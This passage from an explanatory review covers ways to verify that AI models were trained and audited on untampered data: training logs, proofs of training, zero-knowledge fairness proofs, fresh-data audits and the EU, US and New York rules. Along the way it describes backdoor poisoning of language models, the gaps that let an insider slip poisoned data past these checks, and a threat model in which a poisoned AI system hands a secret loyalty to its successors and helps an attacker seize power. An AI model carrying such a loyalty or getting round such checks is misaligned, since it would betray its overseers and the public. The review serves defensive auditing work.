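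In two small case studies of fine-tuning language models, Atlas added less than 8% to training time. The design assumes that the log's operator, the verifier and the hardware are all trustworthy, and it doesn't cover physical attacks on the machines. It was also constrained by limited support for this kind of protection on the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most AI training.

### Proving which data trained the model

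Even a perfect log of a dataset doesn't prove that the company trained its model on it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a protocol meant to provide that proof. The developer gives a verifier the training data, the code and a series of checkpoints saved during training. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so the verifier looks for evidence that takes less compute to obtain.

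It starts by taking away the developer's freedom to choose the random numbers used in training. The developer has to compute the random seed from the data:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \dots \circ H(d_a) \circ s_{\text{rand}}\big),$$

where $H$ is a hash function, $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the training examples, $\circ$ joins strings together and $s_{\text{rand}}$ is a short number of the developer's choice. The seed fixes both the model's initial parameters and the order of the examples. If the developer later claims to have used a dataset that differs by even one example, the seed changes and the new order no longer fits the checkpoints.

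The verifier then tests whether the order does fit, using the fact that a model temporarily does better on text it has just seen. For an example $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, the measure is

$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \text{average error on held-out examples} - \text{error on } d.$$

If the developer reported the data honestly, this measure should be highest at the checkpoint saved right after the model trained on $d$. Testing 1% of the examples this way takes about 1.3% of the computation used in the original run. The verifier can also retrain a few suspicious segments and compare the results with the saved checkpoints.

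On GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, the tests exposed checkpoints that the researchers had made up or spliced together from two runs. The tests also detected when a developer had skipped some of the declared data. Secretly added data were harder to find. The memorisation test missed them because the verifier can't test examples it has never seen. When Choi and colleagues added 5% undeclared computer code to one segment, the parameters moved unusually far in that segment, and retraining that segment confirmed the problem.

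Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection, and that the method can't yet detect inserted backdoors. This is a serious weakness, since 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. An older scheme, proof of learning, also relies on saved checkpoints, and according to *SciCheck* (2026), later work showed that a cheat could forge its logs with fewer resources than honest training requires.

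Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, go further by recording every training update. For each update, their system stores fingerprints of the data, the parameters before and after, and the optimiser's state (the running totals that training uses to size its steps) in a signed, append-only chain. It then repeats a random 1% of the updates to check that the declared data produced the recorded change. In tests on models of up to 2 billion parameters, training took at most 19% longer. The system detected undeclared data with near certainty at the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning.

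Those tests spread the undeclared data evenly over the run. Repeating 1% of updates at random has about a 99% chance of hitting at least one poisoned update if an insider needs 500 of them, but only about a 10% chance if the insider can use just 10, unless the verifier repeats more. The fast version of the system also assumes that the developer can't alter a protected program running on the developer's own machine. If the developer declares the poisoned documents with the rest of the data, the certificate will correctly show that the model trained on them.

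### Proving fairness without revealing the model

The methods described so far expose a lot of confidential material to the verifier. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about secret data without revealing anything else about the data. The company commits to its model's parameters, writes the fairness calculation as a set of equations, and produces a short proof that the committed parameters satisfy them. Anyone can check the proof, typically in seconds or less.

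The calculation determines what the proof establishes. In *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024), the company commits to a model and a dataset, then proves that the gap between groups on that dataset is small. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) also keeps the model secret, but certifies that the model treats similar individuals alike. The method worked for a network with 130 parameters.

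Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, reached 47 million parameters, with a proof that took 343 seconds. They avoided running the model on any records at all. Their proof computes an upper limit on the gap from the parameters and a few statistics about the population, which might come from a census. For logistic regression, the limit is

$$|\text{gap}| \leq L\,|\langle w, \delta \rangle| + 2L\,\langle |w|, \Delta \rangle,$$

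where $w$ holds the model's weights, $\delta$ the differences between the groups' averages for each feature, and $\Delta$ the furthest that anyone's value lies from their group's average. The constant $L$ is 0.25.

This limit can be loose. It is 0.55 for a model with one feature and a weight of 1, if the group averages differ by 0.2 and nobody is more than 1 away from their group's average. A lender could not use it to prove a gap below 0.1, even if the real gap were tiny. Zhang and colleagues found that the limit tracks actual fairness closely, so it may be more useful for comparing models. The limit also applies only to average scores, not to the decisions based on them. If every man scored 0.51 and every woman 0.49, the average gap would be 0.02, but a lender with a cut-off of 0.50 would approve all the men and none of the women.

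In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer of a language model commits to its parameters before the auditor chooses the test material, then proves the model's score on that material. The score can be the difference in prediction error between texts about two groups, or a measure of how the model responds to dangerous requests.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compares the computing resources that proofs require across many systems. The table combines some of its figures with those above. The systems ran on different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable.

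| What the company proves | Largest model | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|
| An upper limit on the fairness gap | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds |
| The score on 512 tokens chosen by an auditor | 13 billion | 131 seconds, for the main operations only |
| One pass through 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes |
| Text generated by the committed model | 31 billion | 53 tokens per second |
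| One step of fine-tuning a small add-on | 13 billion | About 4 minutes |

At 131 seconds each, 1,000 test texts would take about 36 hours on one machine, which is practical for a yearly audit. Proving a training run is much harder. Xia and colleagues report that a proof of one fine-tuning step takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself, partly because it has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduced the time to about 17 seconds per step in its less demanding setting, so a run of 10,000 steps would take about two days to prove. *OVIG* (2026) still describes such proofs as too computationally demanding for the routine training of large models.

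### What a valid proof leaves open

All these proofs start from committed data, and none shows that the data were clean or representative when the company committed to them. The lender's poisoned file from an earlier section is an example. Its own test records gave an equal opportunity difference of zero, although the model wrongly refused 40 women with long career breaks. A zero-knowledge proof of that result would be mathematically valid even though the file was poisoned.

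*Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) explicitly assumes that somebody has authenticated the committed dataset, and excludes forged or freely chosen datasets. Other researchers leave open whether the data is authentic. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, examined nine published schemes for certifying accuracy, fairness or privacy, and found six at least partly vulnerable to a company that prepares its training data dishonestly. In their experiments, a model could have a fairness gap close to 0 on audit data that the company had seen beforehand, and close to 1 on new data from the same population. Standard statistical comparisons of the training and audit data did not reveal the deception.

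Luck and colleagues propose that the company commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh test data, so that it cannot tailor the model to the test. The company then proves the result on that data. They also calculate how much data the auditor needs. Suppose the auditor wants to accept models with a true error rate of 5% or less. With 10,000 fresh records, the auditor can accept any model with a measured error of up to 7%. The chance of rejecting a model whose true error is 5% or less is then below 0.1%, and so is the chance of accepting one whose true error is above 9%. Halving the two-point margins on either side of 7% takes 40,000 records.

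The commitment can also protect customers after the audit, because the company can attach to each decision a proof that the certified model made it. This supports the assumption that the tested model is the one in use. An audit on random fresh records can still miss a backdoor, since the records are unlikely to contain its trigger, and their labels can also be wrong. A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so even an auditor with fresh applications may lack correct labels for the people who matter most.

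A proof can at least let an auditor query data they can't see. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a company first proves that its committed model was trained on its committed data. Auditors can later request any calculation on the model or the data. An auditor of the poisoned file could ask how many of the women with long career breaks are labelled as deserving a loan. The answer, none out of 40, would be a good reason to check those women's repayment records.

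### Keeping the test out of the company's hands

Much of this protection requires no cryptography. If the auditor draws the test records and keeps them, the company can't select them or train on them. The best source is one the company doesn't control, such as a credit bureau or the applicants themselves. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their record with a personal cryptographic key, which would stop a company from duplicating people in its training data. Signatures might also make invented applicants harder to add. The researchers say building such a system efficiently is still an open problem.

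Test material loses its value once the company has seen much of it. Luck and colleagues conclude that audits that reuse such data are unlikely to be secure. The same applies to safety tests, because a developer that runs the auditor's queries on its own servers can store every question. An auditor can write new questions for each round and publish their hash in advance. After the test, the auditor can reveal the questions and prove that nobody changed them to make a particular developer fail.

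Zhang and colleagues' method allows more reuse. A third party can hold a private dataset, prove its summary statistics, and let several companies prove fairness against those statistics without seeing any records. This party could still choose a flattering or unrepresentative dataset, so the auditor needs a reason to trust the third party.

Inside a company, the people who train a model shouldn't be able to edit the test, its labels or its grader. This rule would have stopped the employee who relabelled loan records before anyone split the file, if someone else had labelled the test records independently. It wouldn't stop a manager with authority over both teams. Repeat audits on new cases after deployment can catch changes the company has made to the model, as well as changes in its applicants.

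### Tracking all training data, or only the finished model

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) compares three levels of protection for AI companies. It focuses on an extreme form of secret loyalty, in which a poisoned AI system passes the loyalty on to its successors and eventually helps the attacker seize power. The author thinks such attacks could become catastrophic once AI is as good as human experts at AI research.

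Under Plan A, a company prevents anyone from swapping a widely used model for another, audits the finished model, and keeps a record of all its training data that nobody can secretly alter. Plan B leaves out the training data record. Plan C includes only the audit, so someone could deploy a different model from the one that passed. The author suspects that leading companies were at Plan C in January 2026.

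Plans A and B differ greatly because an attacker under Plan B can add poisoned data that no one will ever examine. Under Plan A, the company can filter the data before training and re-examine it if an audit finds something odd. The author expects Plan B to be insufficient eventually, and thinks it more likely than not that companies will have adopted Plan A by the time the danger is real, since AI could speed up the engineering work. The author still proposes spending about 55% of additional research effort on Plan B and 40% on Plan A. Companies are most likely to be stuck with Plan B if very capable AI arrives within a few years.

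Forethought calls this a rough research note and says it is less confident in the methods and conclusions. The argument is based on what attackers and defenders could do at each level, without experiments that compare them. Forethought also warns that Plan A could fail if an attacker creates harmless-looking data midway through training, which the work on subliminal learning makes more plausible.

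All three plans assume that the company wants to find poisoned data, but in a bias audit the company may be the one tampering. In that case, a complete internal record would help an auditor only if someone outside the company had received commitments to it as it was being created.

### What the rules require

The EU AI Act sets out the most detailed legal duties on this subject. Lafargue and colleagues summarise its Article 9 as requiring providers of high-risk systems to identify risks and reduce them to an acceptable level before deployment. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring.

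Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers to manage the origin, labelling, cleaning and possible biases of their training, validation and test data. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete. Article 15 requires systems to be resilient against attacks, and lists data poisoning among those that providers must address where appropriate. But its general resilience duty concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system, which fits hackers better than a provider that tampers with its own data.

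An audit that complied with these articles could still rest on tampered data. For hiring and credit scoring, providers assess their own conformity. Neither article requires them to file a commitment with anyone outside the company, so a provider could meet the documentation requirements with a selectively cleaned file. The strongest safeguard, found elsewhere in the Act, is that authorities can demand full access to the training, validation and test data where they need it for their work. This access allows the comparisons with the full file that Lafargue and colleagues tested.

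Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to begin on August 2, 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. The current consolidated text of the Act shows whether the dates have changed.

In March 2025, the US standards agency NIST published a revised taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access, and by the stage of learning they target, and it discusses defences and their limits. Auditors can use it as a common vocabulary and a checklist of threats, but it is voluntary and sets no test for a company to pass. Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to write voluntary frameworks with concrete technical guidance because they doubt that market incentives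 alone will produce enough investment in protecting training data.

In May 2025, US security agencies and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued the guidance *AI Data Security*. It advises organisations to track where data came from, verify them with hashes and sign every authorised revision. These steps would protect a company well against an outsider who swaps files, but its own staff could still sign a false label. The guidance is also not binding.

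New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the few laws that require a bias audit by an independent auditor. Since July 2023, the city has enforced a ban on using an automated hiring tool unless it has been audited within the past year and a summary of the results is public. The auditor reports a disparate impact ratio for each group. The law sets no minimum for this ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

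Auditors normally work from historical data on how employers have used the tool. Auditors can't have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but the law doesn't require them to collect the records themselves or compare them with an outside source. An employer could therefore obtain a compliant audit by supplying only selected records.

Enforcement has been weak even for the simpler duty to publish audits. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had students check 391 employers and found 18 published audits. The other employers may not have broken the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their tools. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's review of 32 companies had found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases in the same group. If the city's reviewers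 overlook missing audits, they probably won't notice tampered data in the audits they receive.

Rules that only require disclosure have a similar weakness. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) discusses how hard it is to verify a company's claims about its training data. One way to check these claims is to plant canaries, unique records that leave a recognisable trace in any model trained on them. Canaries can show that a company used data it denied using, but they can't show that it disclosed all its other sources.

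### Cost, trade secrets and privacy

Measures that take very little computation would already prevent a lot of tampering. Hashing 10,000 loan records takes a fraction of a second, and drawing the audit sample after the commitment adds no work. Companies can reasonably object that proofs are expensive. Atlas and Training Witnesses added up to 8% and 19%, respectively, to training time in their tests, which is substantial for a company that spends millions on a single run. Zero-knowledge proofs of training require far more computation, so it makes sense to reserve them for small models or for cases where the parties can't agree on anyone to inspect the data.

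Methods that show the verifier everything, such as Choi and colleagues', make trade secrets harder to protect. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes giving the verifier only hashes of the data and checkpoints. The company loads the real files onto a computer cluster that both sides trust, after confirming that the cluster has no permanent storage and can't communicate with the outside world. The cluster then runs the checks, and the verifier learns the result without seeing the files. Both sides still have to agree on the cluster, which may be harder for rival governments than for a lender and its regulator.

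Privacy law can limit how long a company may keep people's records, but an append-only log is meant to be permanent. The company can resolve much of this conflict by logging only a hash of each record combined with a secret random number, and deleting the record and its number when the law requires it. The remaining hash reveals practically nothing about the person. However, the auditor can no longer check the deleted record, and a dishonest company could use deletion requests as an excuse to remove cases that make it look bad. The log should therefore record when and why each deletion happened, and the auditor can compare deletion rates for men and women, or for approved and refused applicants.
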